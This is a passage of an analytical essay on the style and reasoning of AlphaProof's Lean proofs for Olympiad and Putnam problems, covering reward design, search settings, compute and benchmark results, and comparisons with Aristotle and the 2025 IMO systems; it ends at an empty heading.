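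In AlphaProof's two-line proof of Problem 2 from the 2020 IMO, for example, the first tactic requires proofs that a, b and c are not negative. A person might prove these three facts on separate lines and then use them, making five tactics in total. AlphaProof puts five small `linarith` proofs inside the first tactic, and proves the facts about a and b twice each. The repetition doesn't lower the reward because all five proofs are part of one tactic. The total reward is −2, compared with −5 for the five-tactic version.

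The supplement's proof of Problem A2 from the 1996 Putnam packs even more into one tactic. The problem gives two circles with radii 1 and 3 and centres 10 apart, and asks for all midpoints of segments that join one circle to the other. The answer is a ring around the midpoint of the centres. AlphaProof's first tactic substitutes the definitions of the circles, splits the equality of two sets into two inclusions, unpacks a midpoint, and starts a case split on whether the first circle is connected (all in one piece). This leaves four goals.

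The proof splits into two cases, according to whether a circle is connected. In the first, it uses connectedness to find a suitable point on the circle, and in the second, it derives a contradiction from Mathlib's theorem that circles are connected. The split looks absurd because a circle is obviously connected, but it has the same logical content as the human version, "the circle is connected, so…"

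*alphaproof and the imo*, written before the method was public, suggests that compactness can make a proof harder to understand, and these examples support that.

### Why `suffices` is so common

The published method partly supports Lacker's guess about the order of the steps. Hubert and colleagues describe no later stage that rearranges the proof, so the steps along any one branch appear in the order AlphaProof found them.

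This does not explain why AlphaProof chose `suffices` over `have`, the more usual tactic for introducing an intermediate claim. The two tactics create the same pair of goals in opposite orders:

| Tactic | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|
| `have h : B` | B | the original goal, with h available |
| `suffices h : B` | the original goal, with h available | B |

AlphaProof's search treats the two goals as separate problems, so their order should not matter. Loreaux's explanation has the same weakness, because `have` gives Lean just as much information. The habit was also not universal, since `suffices` appears in only one of the six proofs in the supplement, four times in the proof of the 2018 Putnam problem.

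It also reads quite naturally in that proof. The problem asks for a proof that a certain function never takes the same value at two different points. AlphaProof assumes that it does, considers the function along the line between the two points, and writes in effect, as a textbook could, that it suffices to show that a certain derivative is positive.

### Self-play and harmless symbols

Rewarding short proofs explains the crowded lines, but it doesn't explain `@@↑`, which saves no tactics. Morrison attributed the "insane syntax" to AlphaProof being more like AlphaZero playing against Lean than like Gemini reading human proofs. AlphaZero is an earlier Google DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

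The proportions in the training data support Morrison's view. During the main reinforcement learning, 90% of the examples came from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs, and 10% from Mathlib. The network still had plenty of exposure to human style, because over about a million training steps of 4,096 examples each, it would have trained on each of the 300,000 Mathlib examples more than 1,000 times.

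AlphaProof's training explains how clutter could persist in its proofs. The network learned to reproduce the tactics in successful proofs, so if a tactic contained a useless `@`, training reinforced that too. Failed attempts did not contribute, so symbols that sometimes caused errors would gradually become rarer, but nothing removed the harmless ones.

Utensil Song suspected that Google DeepMind had let the system use all legal Lean syntax, so that strange combinations formed almost token by token. This is close to what the article describes. The network writes each tactic as text, one token at a time, and any string that Lean can run successfully is a legal move. But the search chooses between whole tactics, not between tokens. Song also expected that a smaller range of moves would make the system more efficient and its code easier to read, but the article reports no experiment that tests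 this.

Song's account explains how odd syntax could arise, and the training explains why it stayed. Two details of the search also bear on it.

- If two tactics in a batch lead to the same goals, the search keeps the one with the lower cost, which rises with the length of the text and the time Lean takes to run it. So `u (-a)` would probably beat the cluttered version if both came up together. With only six tactics in a batch, the plain version may not be there.
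- Once a tactic is in the batch, the search pays little attention to how unusual it is. Under the published settings, a tactic to which the network gives a probability of one in a million gets about 94% of the weight of one with a probability of one half.

The plain form therefore had a small advantage, but only in direct competition with the cluttered one.

### How the induction on 12 survived

An induction that achieves nothing is harder to explain, because it adds a tactic to the proof. Lacker compared it to the behaviour of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's earlier Go program, which would waste moves when it was winning because its only objective was to win, by any margin. He argued that a proof with a few pointless steps is likewise just as valid as one without them.

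A forum member called Jacob said that Leela, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, once had a similar problem. Its developers dealt with it partly by adding an output that estimates how many moves are left in the game.

AlphaProof already had something very similar, since the prover network estimates how many tactics the proof still needs. Rute had listed this among the possibilities in July 2024, along with a version that uses the exponential of the number. The search uses the exponential version. If a proof needs T more tactics, its score is

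0.99ᵀ⁻¹.

A goal that needs 30 more tactics scores about 0.747, and one that needs 31 scores about 0.740. AlphaProof did penalize wasted steps, contrary to what Lacker's comparison implies, but each one lowered the score by only 1%. An error in the network's estimate could easily outweigh this penalty.

The induction on 12 also incurred the smallest penalty a useless induction can. It added one tactic to the main branch. The other branch, which `congr 26` closes at once, added no penalty because it was much shorter.

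The penalty for each proof step applied during training and guided the search, but nobody used it to edit the finished proof. The search and the test-time training both stop at the first complete proof, so AlphaProof would not have gone on to search for a second proof of Problem 2 without the induction.

Judging by the search settings, an idle step could even have been useful. By the published formula, after the network proposes its first six tactics for a goal, it proposes no more until the search has passed through that point about 2,150 times. Starting an induction on 12 creates a new point in the tree with essentially the same goal, and the network immediately proposes six tactics there. If the original six were poor, the induction would have used one tactic to get a fresh set of suggestions. This is a plausible way for a pointless step to end up in a successful proof, but there is no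 evidence that it happened in Problem 2, and the settings may have been different in July 2024.

The supplement contains other idle steps. Problem A3 of the 2016 Putnam concerns a function f that satisfies

f(x) + f(1 − 1/x) = arctan x

for every x except 0, and asks for the integral of f from 0 to 1. AlphaProof's proof begins with `inhabit Real`, which makes a particular real number available as a default example. The proof has no apparent need for one. Later it splits into two cases, according to whether there are any real numbers at all. One tactic disposes of the case in which there are none, and the proof carries on as before. Like the induction on 12, this split adds one step to the main branch and a side branch that is practically free.

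The second line of the same proof contains the key idea. Replacing x with 1 − 1/x three times in a row gives back x, so the condition on f yields three equations in three unknown values. Solving them gives

2f(x) = arctan x − arctan(1 − 1/x) + arctan(1/(1 − x)).

AlphaProof writes down an equivalent formula right after the idle step `inhabit Real`, so such an opening is a poor sign of how good the next step will be.

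### Could useless steps buy thinking time?

Language models sometimes give better answers if they first produce extra text, even when that text has no useful content. Myers wondered whether AlphaProof had similarly learned to insert harmless steps while working out what to do next. If so, the useless steps might show where it predicted difficulty, and would be worth studying.

Myers's explanation depends on a model being able to use its earlier output. A chatbot can do this because its extra words become part of its later input. The prover network starts afresh with each goal, and the goal after the first line of the induction on 12 is essentially the same as the one before it. Any computation that went into choosing the induction is therefore lost, except for its effect on the search tree, so the explanation almost certainly fails for this step.

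It could still apply inside a single tactic. The network can use the tokens it has already written in that tactic, so a few redundant symbols before `-a` would give it extra computation before it commits to the important part. The article offers no evidence for or against this. One could test it by preventing the network from writing such symbols and seeing whether it solved fewer problems.

Useless facts are a more interesting case, because they stay in the list of hypotheses that the network receives as input. Problem A2 of the 2002 Putnam is to prove that, given any five points on a sphere, some hemisphere, including its edge, contains at least four of them. The usual solution cuts the sphere in half with a plane through the centre and two of the points. At least two of the other three points must lie on the same side, so that hemisphere contains at least four points, counting the two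 on its edge.

To find the plane, AlphaProof builds a 3-by-3 matrix from two of the points and a row of zeros. The row of zeros makes the determinant 0, so some nonzero vector is perpendicular to both points, and that vector gives the plane's direction. Shortly before this, AlphaProof also proves that an all-zero matrix has determinant 0, which the rest of the proof does not seem to need.

The useless fact was already among the hypotheses when the network proposed the useful matrix, and the same Mathlib theorem proves both. It may have acted as a reminder, a little like the effect Myers had in mind, or it could equally have been a failed first attempt at the same idea that was never removed. The finished proof doesn't show which explanation is right.

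### Is tidying easier than proving?

Jiang thought Google DeepMind could probably train a separate network to improve the proofs, and that this would be easier than finding them. Rute agreed that the technology of the time could clean them up, because language models are very good at style.

Jason Gross objected that improving a proof can be as hard as finding one. He imagined a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ that checks every case. Shortening it to the length of the real proof would be about as hard as proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Rute replied that he had meant making a proof more idiomatic and understandable, not replacing it with a completely different one, and Gross accepted the distinction.

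Some of AlphaProof's oddities are much harder to remove than others. A simple program could delete a pair of brackets or an `@` and ask Lean whether the proof still works. It could remove the induction on 12 in much the same way, by deleting the opening line and the trivial case. Crowded lines are harder, because someone has to decide which facts deserve their own lines and names. A reader of the 2018 Putnam proof would also want to know why 2rv + su is the right quantity to square, and an editor would have to work that out because the code doesn't explain it. *alphaproof and the imo* reports little success in asking a language model to tidy the code, and this may be part of the reason.

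Gross thought that a system could learn to write shorter proofs without human examples, but would need them to learn to write idiomatic ones. He suggested rewarding the proof term that Lean can check with the least computation. That would discourage the induction on 12, which makes the proof term larger. It would not discourage `(u<|@@↑(( (-a ))))`, because Lean discards the extra symbols before it builds the proof term. It also would not favour spreading an argument over several lines. AlphaProof's existing reward for short proofs had helped to make its proofs dense.

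Morrison pointed out that a mathematician may not need to read the proof. Researchers often come up with a smaller statement that would help with a larger problem, without knowing whether it is true. An "inhuman weird self-trained incomprehensible AI" that could sometimes answer "yes" would then be very useful, even if nobody understood its proof.

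## Is brute force a fair description?

Gowers described AlphaProof's enumeration of candidate answers as "brute-force-like", but finding the proofs was a separate task. The useless steps and odd syntax in the proofs can make it look as if AlphaProof tried everything until something worked. A proof can be called brute force because a program searched through a huge number of tactic sequences, because the argument splits into many mechanical cases, or because it relies on automation tactics.

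AlphaProof's search used a great deal of computation, but it was guided. Readers have reported a long mechanical case analysis only in the proof of Problem 6. The automation tactics in the proofs are standard Mathlib tools that people also use.

### Why blind search fails

If a proof takes 50 tactics and each step has six options, there are 6⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about 10³⁹. A computer checking a billion sequences per second would need more than 10²² years to try them all, over a trillion times the age of the universe.

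A truly blind search would do even worse, because the prover network has already suggested the six options. Human-written tactics average about 17 tokens. Even with only 100 possible tokens, there would be 10³⁴ strings of that length, and Lean would reject nearly all of them. A blind search would be unlikely to complete even one useful step.

Hubert and colleagues describe searches that are tiny by comparison. They measure search in simulations. Each simulation follows one path through the tree and usually ends with the network suggesting six new tactics. With 300 simulations per problem, the trained system solved about 30% of past non-geometry Olympiad problems. An exhaustive search with six options per goal would need 259 simulations just to list every sequence of up to four tactics.

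Some of AlphaProof's proofs are even shorter, such as the two-tactic proof of Problem 2 from 2020. Six options at each of two steps make only 36 sequences, which any computer could check. The difficult part was writing two such long and specific tactics, which the network generated.

Training also mattered more than the size of the search. Earlier versions of the network could not solve 30% of the problems even with far more simulations.

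The search settings also discourage trying everything. The search scores an untried tactic as if it needed 32 more steps than the network estimates for the current goal, so it tends to follow a promising tactic for a while before trying the alternatives.

### What the computation bought

Van Doorn was curious how much computing power Google DeepMind had used. The *Nature* article measures it in TPU-days, each a day's work by one of Google's chips for neural networks. The main reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, and producing the Lean statements for it took about 100,000 more. A single chip would need nearly 500 years for both. For the three contest problems, the article gives the time but not the number of chips, so their total is unknown.

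The benchmark results show more clearly what extra computation achieved. They cover 258 past Olympiad problems and 189 Putnam problems, none used in training.

| Average computation per problem | Method | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Test-time reinforcement learning | 53.9% | 45.5% |
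| 500 TPU-days | Test-time reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof solved about 27 more Olympiad problems when its search was increased from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours. With 500 TPU-days of test-time reinforcement learning, it solved about another 38.

However, 500 TPU-days is 1,000 times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours, so the higher score may not be due entirely to the learning method. With tree search alone, the Olympiad score rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in computation. If that trend had continued, search alone would have reached about 56% at 500 TPU-days, close to the 58.3% for test-time reinforcement learning. Search might well level off before then, and Hubert and colleagues say that the extra training often finds proofs that more search would not. But they do not report a search that used 500 TPU-days, so we can't tell from the table how much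 the learning itself added.

In July 2024, Rute asked whether the three days went into one giant search tree, many separate trees or further training. The settings in the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper suggest many modest searches, with training in between. During test-time training, the first attempt at a problem gets 125 simulations, and the number doubles after each failure. The main training stage capped it at 16,000, which 125 reaches after seven doublings. The supplement gives no separate cap for test-time training.

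Most of these attempts were on variants of the contest problem. Gemini wrote many of them, using 791 human-curated problem-variant pairs as examples. Promising variants served as starting points for up to 15 further rounds. The article's summary mentions millions of variants, while its methods section mentions hundreds of thousands per problem, so the larger figure may cover several problems.

Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaProof's method to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to solve a related problem first. The approach is therefore familiar, but a contestant might try a handful of special cases, and no person could follow it on AlphaProof's scale.

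It is also unclear how much the tree search contributed. In Wieser's forum thread, Jiang quoted Stanislas Polu, who had worked on earlier AI theorem provers and had never convinced himself that tree search was better than generating proofs directly and retraining on the successful ones. The article compares larger and smaller searches but reports no version without tree search. If Polu's doubts are justified, "brute-force search" describes AlphaProof even less well, since most of its strength would come from what the network had learned.

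### How mechanical are the cases?

None of the three proofs could work by checking every example, because Problem 1 concerns all real numbers, Problem 2 all pairs of positive integers, and Problem 6 all aquaesulian functions. Where the proofs split into cases, each case is a general possibility, such as "the first of the two equations holds".

The reconstructed proof of Problem 1 needs only a split between even and odd values of ⌊α⌋. AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2 follows the two-exponent argument that people use. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, a preview of the 2025 contest, calls this solution "reasonably human-like".

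The preview is much harsher about Problem 6. It says AlphaProof solved the problem "in a very brute-force way", unlike any of the seven official solutions, and suggests that most mathematicians would see such "grind it out" reasoning as a dead end for most interesting problems. This assessment closely matches the one in *alphaproof and the imo*, so it adds little independent evidence about the proof.

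Brute force is a fair description of the upper-bound proof in that checking the cases is mechanical, but choosing substitutions that close them quickly is not. Each use of the problem's condition requires values for x and y and splits the proof into two cases. With five numbers to choose from, such as 0, a, −a, f(a) and f(−a), there are 25 possible pairs, so ten uses in a row allow about 10¹⁴ different choices. A poor choice adds two cases and no progress, and ten splits that never lead to a contradiction leave 1,024 cases.

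AlphaProof's proof of the 2002 Putnam problem about five points on a sphere is a smaller example. The proof contains a good idea, a neat matrix trick for finding the dividing plane, but handles the rest mechanically. AlphaProof takes the three remaining points one at a time and checks which side each is on, using five splits to produce six cases that a person would deal with in one sentence.

### Do the automation tactics do the real work?

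AlphaProof relied on automation. Hubert and colleagues compiled tactics it used often, including `linarith`, into faster code, which made some of them run six times as fast. Loreaux wanted to know the proportions of different tactics in the contest proofs, but nobody in the thread posted a count.

The searches inside these tactics are usually small. Six facts, for example, give only 21 pairwise products, counting squares. `nlinarith` can try such products quickly, but it depends on having the right facts, such as the square that AlphaProof supplied in the 2018 Putnam proof.

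The team also set a time limit for each tactic and capped the size of whole numbers, to prevent runaway computations. AlphaProof therefore couldn't leave Lean to run an enormous calculation until it finished.

Using `nlinarith` to prove an inequality is a poor reason to call a proof brute force, even if the line is hard to read. People writing proofs on paper often leave similar work to the reader with a phrase such as "by routine algebra".

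### Do Olympiad problems suit heavy computation?

Gowers considered the result "way beyond" what pure brute-force search could do, and the numbers above support his view. But some forum critics argued that Olympiad problems suit heavy computation because a program can test small cases, notice a pattern and try standard methods much faster than a person.

"Brute force" is a good description of how a program might guess an answer. It describes the proofs less well, because testing small cases does not produce ab + 1 in Problem 2 or prove a bound for every function in Problem 6. The critics are right that computation mattered, but much of it went into training the network to choose better steps.

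Buzzard's criticism was instead that Olympiad problems can be solved with a short list of techniques, which leaves out calculus and group theory. He did not think this made the problems routine. The same evening he guessed that undergraduate exams would be easier for AI, because the Olympiad requires more original thinking.

Hubert and colleagues partly agree with him, acknowledging that competition problems use a "known fixed library of mathematical concepts" and that research would also require new concepts. A short list of techniques makes guided search much more practical, since the network has fewer kinds of step to learn. But a solver must still work out how to use them. For example, any such list would include Euler's theorem, but the solver would have to find the number ab + 1.

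The mathematician Will Sawin made a related point in the thread about a collection of unsolved problems. He wrote that known techniques might be enough for some of them, but that finding out which techniques solve which problems would itself be an achievement.

When the *Nature* article appeared, Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* collected comments from five Spanish experts, who disagreed about creativity. Marta Macho-Stadler, a mathematician, thought some problems need a lot of creativity and that "creativity is a human capacity". Clara Grima, also a mathematician, thought the work had shown an AI achieving ingenuity, the quality people consider most human.

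Teodoro Calonge, a computer scientist, said such results came from making small changes to exercises in a vast database. He expected AI to fail on a problem unlike any it had seen. AlphaProof did depend on similar problems, but for the contest it made many of them itself, starting from a new problem.

Ramón López de Mántaras, an AI researcher, emphasised the computing power and the human expertise needed to state problems formally. In his view, AlphaProof doesn't understand mathematical concepts at all. Carles Sierra, another AI researcher, valued the guarantee that each step is logically sound. An elegant proof and a tedious list of cases can both have that guarantee, so it doesn't help settle whether AlphaProof used brute force. None of the five discussed a particular proof, so their comments are better evidence of how experts saw the system than of how it solved the problems.

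*Nature* also published a commentary by computer scientist Talia Ringer, for which mathematicians tried AlphaProof themselves. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists it as *Mathematicians put AI model AlphaProof to the test*. Such trials can address Buzzard's doubt more directly than an Olympiad can, because users can choose problems outside the competition syllabus.

### What the unsolved problems suggest

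AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, which suggests that computing power alone was not enough. Jiang had expected combinatorics to be its best subject, since a computer can count cases and simulate games.

Problem 5 shows why simulation is not enough. Its board has 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, with one monster in every row except the first and last, and no two monsters in the same column. There are 2023! ways to place them (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 2,023), a number with more than 5,800 digits. Wieser pointed out in the thread that simulating a game can suggest a strategy, but proves that the strategy works only if the simulation covers everything the opponent could do.

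Problem 3 is about a sequence of positive integers in which, from some point on, each term counts how often the previous term has appeared so far. Starting from 1, the sequence is

1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, …

Contestants had to prove that the terms in odd positions or the terms in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle. Here the terms in even positions are always 1. A computer can produce millions of terms from many starting lists, but a proof has to cover every starting list.

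The Olympiad benchmark shows the same weakness on a larger scale.

| Average computation per problem | Algebra (107 problems) | Number theory (74) | Combinatorics (77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Heavy computation helps AlphaProof much more in some subjects than in others. Increasing the search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours raised its number theory score by almost 23 points, but its combinatorics score by only about two points, or roughly two problems. Even with 500 TPU-days per problem, it left about four-fifths of the combinatorics problems unsolved.

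One possible reason is that combinatorics is hard to express in Lean. Experts spent the first day trying to state Problem 5 in Lean, without success, and llllvvuu noted in the thread that people find both the statements and the solutions of such problems very hard to formalize. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the team's autoformalization succeeded on 81.3% of algebra problems, 76.9% of number theory problems and 33.3% of combinatorics problems. AlphaProof therefore probably trained on fewer faithful Lean versions of combinatorics problems.

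Experts wrote the benchmark statements by hand, so bad automatic translation of the test problems can't directly explain the low score. Problem 3 also doesn't look hard to state, since it needs only a sequence and a way to count.

Thin library support is another possible reason. Mathlib's gaps in geometry were serious enough that the team left ordinary Olympiad geometry out of the benchmark, but they included combinatorics. The team also added about 100 elementary theorems and a few definitions of its own. Good library support doesn't guarantee success, however. Mathlib covers linear algebra well, but AlphaProof solved only 38.9% of the 18 linear algebra problems in the Putnam test set.

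The remaining possibility is that these problems need a kind of reasoning that AlphaProof was worse at. Epoch AI argues that Problems 3 and 5 had no "grind it out" solution and required contestants to understand a deeper structure. It also notes that only three of the previous ten Olympiads had two combinatorics problems at least this hard, so the 2024 exam was unusually unfavorable to AlphaProof.

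Systems that write in ordinary language provide a partial check, because they don't depend on Lean. In a test reported by Epoch AI, o4-mini-high failed to solve Problem 5 in 100 attempts. In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems in ordinary language. The one it missed, a tiling problem, was also combinatorial. These are different systems and only two problems, but the results suggest that some of the difficulty would have remained even if Lean and Mathlib had handled combinatorics perfectly.

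## What can a finished proof tell us about how the machine reasoned?

Readers who infer how AlphaProof reasoned from its finished code can reach quite different conclusions from the same proof. A reader who finds ab + 1 in its proof of Problem 2 may conclude that the system thought of it much as a person would, while one who notices the induction on 12 may conclude that it was stumbling around. On the day of the announcement, Lacker took the repeated `suffices` as a sign that the search had jumped ahead. Five hours later, in Wieser's forum thread, Buzzard remarked that the code was "often arguing forwards".

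Readers can often infer how a person reasoned from their finished proof. Someone who writes a neat proof using ab + 1 has usually understood why that number helps, and a doubtful reader can ask them. For AlphaProof, readers have only the proof's code and the published description of the method.

### What the text leaves out

A Lean file contains only the path that succeeded. During AlphaProof's main training, a single search could run up to 16,000 simulations. With six new tactics suggested per simulation, that is close to 100,000 suggestions. A finished proof of 50 tactics would contain about one in 2,000 of them, and nothing from earlier searches that failed.

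Very different searches could therefore end in the same published proof of Problem 2. The prover network might have suggested ab + 1 on its first attempt, or only after trying a + b, ab − 1 and hundreds of other numbers. Or Gemini might have written a variant of the problem that already mentioned ab + 1, and the network might have learned to use the number from that variant.

Neither Lean's check nor the training favoured clear proofs over obscure ones, so the lack of an explanation in a proof is weak evidence that the system had no plan. The training gave a well-directed search and a lucky one the same reward if their proofs had the same length.

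The experts' English comments, by contrast, make the code look more familiar. A comment that names Euler's theorem may describe the mathematics accurately, but anyone who reads it first will then see a standard argument in the code.

Readers can draw firmer conclusions from a proof when they also know how the system works. One sample proof in the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper solves Problem A1 of the 2000 Putnam. The problem is to find the possible values for the sum of the squares of an infinite list of positive numbers whose sum is A. The possible values are all the numbers strictly between 0 and A².

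To reach a given value, AlphaProof uses a geometric series, in which each term is a fixed multiple a of the one before, and scales it so that the total is A. The sum of the squares is then

A²(1 − a)/(1 + a).

As a rises from 0 to 1, the sum of the squares falls continuously from A² to 0, so it passes through every value in between. For example, if A is 1 and the target is 1/2, then a is 1/3 and the series is 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on. A student would very likely choose the same kind of series.

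The scaled series first appears in the code inside a single tactic. AlphaProof's tree search chooses between whole tactics, so the prover network must have come up with the formula and written it in one go. The proof also cites the Mathlib theorems it uses for the sum of a geometric series and for intermediate values. The code doesn't show where the network got the idea, or how many other suggestions came first.

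### Three explanations for a shared idea

A machine's proof and a human's proof may share an idea because the problem has only one short solution, which anyone who solves it will probably find. The machine may also have learned the idea from human mathematics during training, or found it independently because it worked.

| Explanation | Which problems should show a resemblance | Effect of removing human training material |
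|---|---|---|
| The problem has few short proofs | Mainly those for which people also know only one approach | Fewer problems solved, perhaps, but the same ideas in the solutions |
| Training carried human ideas in | Also those with many equally short proofs, where the machine should prefer the routes that people write about most | Much less resemblance |
| The machine found the idea itself | Any for which the human idea also works well in Lean, whether or not it is popular | The idea still appears, but only after the machine has practised |

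These explanations can be true together. A lack of other short proofs explains why a solver needs ab + 1, but not where the solver gets the idea.

Problem 2 doesn't show where AlphaProof's approach came from, because there may be no practical solution without ab + 1. Problem 6 is a little more informative, because AlphaProof apparently took a long route through cases although a short human proof exists. This is some evidence that training didn't simply transfer human habits, since the usual opening moves for a functional equation should have been among the first to transfer. The Putnam problem about sums of squares allows other families of series, so the choice of a geometric series wasn't forced. But geometric series have by far the simplest formulas, and Mathlib has a theorem for their sum. The choice could therefore reflect human habits, the simplicity of the formulas, or the contents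 of Mathlib.

### How much human mathematics went in

Morrison suggested that AlphaProof was more like AlphaZero than like a reader of human proofs, which supports the idea that it found its proofs independently. However, every stage of its training drew on human sources.

| Stage | Human material | What it could pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, read about 50 times | Ideas and techniques described in ordinary language |
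| Training on Mathlib | 300,000 pairs of goals and tactics | Human proof steps, and a first estimate of how long proofs take |
| Main reinforcement learning | About a million problems in ordinary language, turned into 80 million Lean statements, plus about 3,500 that people had put into Lean | A sense of which statements matter, but no solutions |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 791 examples of problems and their variants | Human ways of approaching a hard problem |

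The pre-training text in the first row matters even though it contained no Lean code. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that it may have included discussions or solutions of past competition problems in ordinary language. It could therefore have contained written solutions to Problem 4 of the 2005 Olympiad, Chen's precedent for the ab + 1 technique. The team filtered the later set of Lean statements to remove anything too similar to its test problems, which included past Olympiad problems, but did not apply this filter to the pre-training text. Nobody outside the team can tell whether the network was trained on text describing the trick.

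AlphaProof picked up human taste from the million problems it practised on, although they came without human proofs. People usually set a competition problem because they know a neat solution. A system that practises on such problems will be rewarded for the methods that solve them, so its ideas would resemble human ones even if it discovered every proof by itself.

Some of AlphaProof's training was less like human practice. Translating the original problems into Lean produced about 80 statements per problem on average, and a faulty translation could be an interesting problem that nobody had posed. AlphaProof also used half its attempts in main training to try to disprove statements.

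The supplement's figures for the learning stage support both sides. During main training, Hubert and colleagues stored up to 60 million goal-and-tactic pairs from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs, 200 times as many as came from Mathlib. But Mathlib always supplied a tenth of each training batch, so when the store was full, each Mathlib pair was about 22 times as likely to be drawn as each of AlphaProof's own. At test time, a quarter of the training examples came from a mixture of Mathlib and samples from the main-trained model.

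The article also notes a limit to the comparison with AlphaZero. A chess program can start every game from the same position and reach all the others by playing, but theorem proving has no such starting position, so somebody has to supply the problems. Jiang had made a similar point in Wieser's thread the day the proofs appeared. A system "in the true alphazero spirit", he wrote, would receive only the Lean library and instructions to prove theorems. AlphaProof instead trained on competition-style problems, an approach he thought was probably easier but less likely to carry over to other mathematics.

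Human ideas could also reach AlphaProof through the variants used for test-time training. Hubert and colleagues prompted Gemini to imitate strategies that mathematicians use, such as looking for an analogy, and some of its output consisted of simulated proof steps. If one of these variants contained a key idea, Gemini would have supplied that idea and AlphaProof would have learned to use it.

Morrison's reading was meant to explain the strange syntax, and it does that well. It is much less reliable on where the mathematical ideas came from, because people chose nearly all the starting points and a language model trained on human text suggested intermediate ones. Morrison did not treat the matter as settled, and worried in the same post that future AI systems and mathematicians might not understand each other.

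### A system that writes down its plan

Some later systems leave more to inspect. Aristotle, built by the AI company Harmonic, produced Lean proofs of five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. According to the Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025), the system starts with a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into small lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. A tree search then tries to prove them. If the main theorem still lacks a proof, the system revises its plan using the list of lemmas, each now marked as proved or unproved.

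Aristotle's search also mixes words with code. Before each step, the model reasons in text that it cannot see again later. It can also write comments in the code, which it sees again along with its previous steps. The team forced it to write comments at first, but later in training the reward for successful proofs was enough to make it keep writing them. Myers's idea that a prover might write extra text to get more time to think therefore fits Aristotle much better than AlphaProof.

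A reader with the drafts, the lemma lists and the comments could follow much of how Aristotle reached a proof. The finished proof alone would still be a poor guide to that process, as two of the 2025 solutions show.

Problem 4 is about infinite sequences in which each term depends on the divisors of the one before. One of Aristotle's informal drafts confused a sequence that always decreases with one that decreases at some point. Aristotle repaired the mistake while translating the argument into Lean. The comments in the final version describe the repaired argument, so someone who read only that version would not know about the mistake.

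In Problem 5, a game for two players, Aristotle needed an upper bound for

√((k − 1)q) + √(2k − q).

Aristotle's first proof used calculus. Setting the derivative with respect to q equal to zero gives q = 2(k − 1), where the expression reaches its largest value, k√2. Aristotle later replaced this proof with a direct call to `nlinarith`, which contains no derivative. A reader who saw only the new version might reasonably suppose that Aristotle had found the bound by manipulating squares.

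After the search, Harmonic also uses software to apply style suggestions, remove unnecessary steps and look for shorter versions of its proofs. An opening like the induction on 12 would be an obvious candidate for removal. The resulting proofs are easier to read than AlphaProof's code but are a less faithful record of the search.

Aristotle's resemblance to human mathematicians also comes partly from how its training proofs were selected. When a training problem came with an informal proof, a judging model estimated whether the Lean proof followed it, and the team discarded Lean proofs that did not. The published description of AlphaProof's training includes no equivalent step, so this filter is one reason Aristotle's proofs might look more human than AlphaProof's.

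### The straightforward route in 2025

Google's and OpenAI's language models solved the same five problems in 2025, writing in ordinary prose. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared their solutions with human ones and found that the solutions to Problems 3, 4 and 5 took the straightforward route that people also take.

Problem 3 is a good example of why. It concerns functions f on the positive integers for which f(a) always divides

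bᵃ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾.

Setting a and b equal to the same prime p shows that f(p) divides pᵖ, so f(p) is either 1 or a power of p. Suppose it is a power of p greater than 1. Then p divides f(p), and setting a = p shows that p divides bᵖ − f(b)ᶠ⁽ᵖ⁾ for every b. By Fermat's little theorem, raising a number to the power p leaves its remainder on division by p unchanged. Raising it to the power f(p) repeats that step, so the remainder is still unchanged. So p divides b − f(b) for every b. If this happens for infinitely many primes, f(b) must equal b.

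*Aristotle* presents its system's definition of the set of primes with f(p) > 1 as an example of a useful new concept that the problem statement does not suggest. The definition is useful, but a solver who tries primes will soon want to know which of them have f(p) > 1. Chen's solution divides the primes in a similar way at its second step, and Epoch AI found that the language models' proofs followed Chen's outline with minor variations.

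According to the same paper, there is "essentially just one argument" for Problem 4. So we would expect the agreement on these problems if they have few short solutions. We would also expect it from models that learned from human text. Epoch AI adds that the five solved problems were not very hard. They ranged from 5 to 25 on Chen's difficulty scale, while the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 solutions therefore do not show whether the likeness would hold on a problem where the obvious approach fails.

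Problem 1, the easiest for people, showed the clearest difference. It asks about covering a triangular grid of points with n lines, some of which are not parallel to any side of the triangle. The usual human solution shows that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side. The grid has 3n − 3 boundary points, and a line that does not run along a side meets at most two of them, so n such lines would cover at most 2n, which is too few. Removing the line along the side leaves a smaller triangle, and repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3.

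Google's and OpenAI's models used the same reduction but needed paragraphs of algebra for what Chen does in a sentence. A writer at Epoch AI suspects that they lack anything like spatial intuition. Aristotle departed further from the human approach by studying permutations that leave no item in its original place. Harmonic says this is because the geometric fact, though obvious, is awkward to state and prove in Lean.

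Google's and OpenAI's solutions were in prose, so Lean cannot be the reason they used algebra. It may well be the reason Aristotle did. The language a system has to write in can make its argument unfamiliar, just as the problem can make an argument familiar.

### AlphaProof's successor

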